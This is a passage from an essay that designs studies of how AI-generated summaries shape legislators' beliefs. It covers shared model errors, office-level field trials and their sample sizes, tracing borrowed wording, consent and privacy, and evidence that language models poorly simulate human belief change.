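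Kim and colleagues also report that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This 60% is an agreement rate, so it can't be used as r in the formula. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better models could make fewer mistakes overall but have more of the remaining ones in common.

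The experiment can estimate how much of the error is shared. If officials who read the same AI summary make more similar errors than officials who read different summaries of the same source, part of the error comes from the individual text. If the beliefs of officials who read summaries differ in the same direction from those of officials who read the source, whichever model wrote the summary, the models share a slant, and a second model's summary would give little protection against it.

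### Trials in working offices

A trial with staggered access would test how summaries affect officials' beliefs in their everyday work, where they choose what to summarize, talk to colleagues and may never open the summary. An experiment in which officials read what researchers give them does not reproduce these conditions. A legislature that planned to buy a summarizing tool could give it to randomly chosen offices in January and to the rest in June, then compare officials' beliefs in the two groups during the months between. Major news would reach both groups at the same time, so it would not explain a difference on its own.

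Several other things could distort the comparison between offices with and without the tool. Staff in offices without it might use a free chatbot or receive summaries from colleagues who have it. The supplier might change the model halfway through. If the offices most eager for the tool got it first, instead of being chosen at random, the comparison would partly measure their eagerness.

Low use also shrinks the measured effect. If only 40% of staff use the tool, a 5-point effect on users becomes a 2-point difference between offices, and the number of staff needed per group rises from 251 to about 1,570. Staff in the same office influence each other, which raises the number again. With ten people per office and a correlation of 0.2 between their changes in belief, it is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 4,400. Few legislatures could provide that many staff, so a field trial is a poor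 way to detect small changes in belief.

Field trials are better suited to tracing where a summary's wording is reused. Researchers could list phrases, figures and errors that appear in the AI summaries but not in the sources, then search for them in briefing notes, speeches and hearing transcripts. If a summary described developers' tests as "marking their own homework" and a senator used that phrase in a hearing a week later, the phrase might have come from the summary.

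An official who repeats a phrase from an AI summary might have picked it up from a newspaper, or from a staff member who asked the same model a similar question. Random assignment can separate these explanations. Researchers could prepare two equally accurate summaries, one that says "government approval" and another that says "a federal license", and randomly choose which one each office receives. If the offices that got "license" then use that word more often, the summaries caused the difference. This would show that the summaries changed officials' wording, but not that they changed anyone's beliefs. Many briefings are confidential, so public records would show only part of how the wording spread.

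### Consent and debriefing

Officials act on what they believe, so an experiment that misleads them could affect people who never agreed to take part. The researchers shouldn't add errors to the summaries, because summaries from current models will already contain whatever errors are typical. They should tell participants in advance that some texts may be inaccurate, and avoid disputes that participants are due to vote or advise on before the study ends.

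At the end of the study, each participant should receive both sources, the certified claims and a list of the errors in the text they read. Correcting officials straight after the reading would make it impossible to see whether the distortion lasts, but waiting until the four-week follow-up leaves them misinformed. One compromise is to withhold any summary with a dangerous error before the study begins and report how many were withheld. The measured distortion would then be somewhat lower than in ordinary use.

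The study also needs to protect officials' privacy. Field could tell AI experts that the survey collected no personal information because they answered everything in one sitting. A follow-up requires a code that links each person's answers, and a leaked answer about a contested bill could embarrass an official. The team should store the codes separately from names and delete the link after the last round. If a college or department runs the study during working hours, it should let people decline without their superiors finding out.

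### Why simulated officials are no substitute

A July 2026 test suggests that researchers would get unreliable results if they had a language model play the officials. They might consider doing so because officials are hard to recruit and a model could read thousands of summaries overnight, reporting a new estimate after each one.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts in football. They read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person from a profile of their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic.

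None of the six models could reproduce the participants' starting views from these profiles, and when they worked from starting views they had generated themselves, they all got the final views wrong too. When the researchers supplied the real starting views, five of the six showed no overall bias. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out in that measure, and the models' predictions for individuals were still wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale.

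The models also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and the distribution of final answers differed significantly from people's for all six models. The models' rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings. This last failure is the most damaging for a study of summaries, which depends on knowing which of two texts will change a reader's beliefs more.

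Wording that made no difference to people also affected some models' simulated participants. When the question presented a basic income as something everyone should receive, support among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants fell by 0.54 points after they read the comments. When it presented the opposite view, their support barely changed. The real participants' support fell by similar amounts in both cases, 0.43 and 0.36 points. A simulated experiment could therefore show a framing effect that would not occur among real officials.

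The participants were members of the public reading social media comments, and newer models may do better. But even with a better model, researchers would have to survey the officials, because the test suggests that a simulation needs real starting views. A model may also overlook the same omissions as the model that wrote the summary, such as a missing objection that a specialist would notice at once. Simulated answers are still useful for finding confusing questions and testing the analysis before any officials take part.
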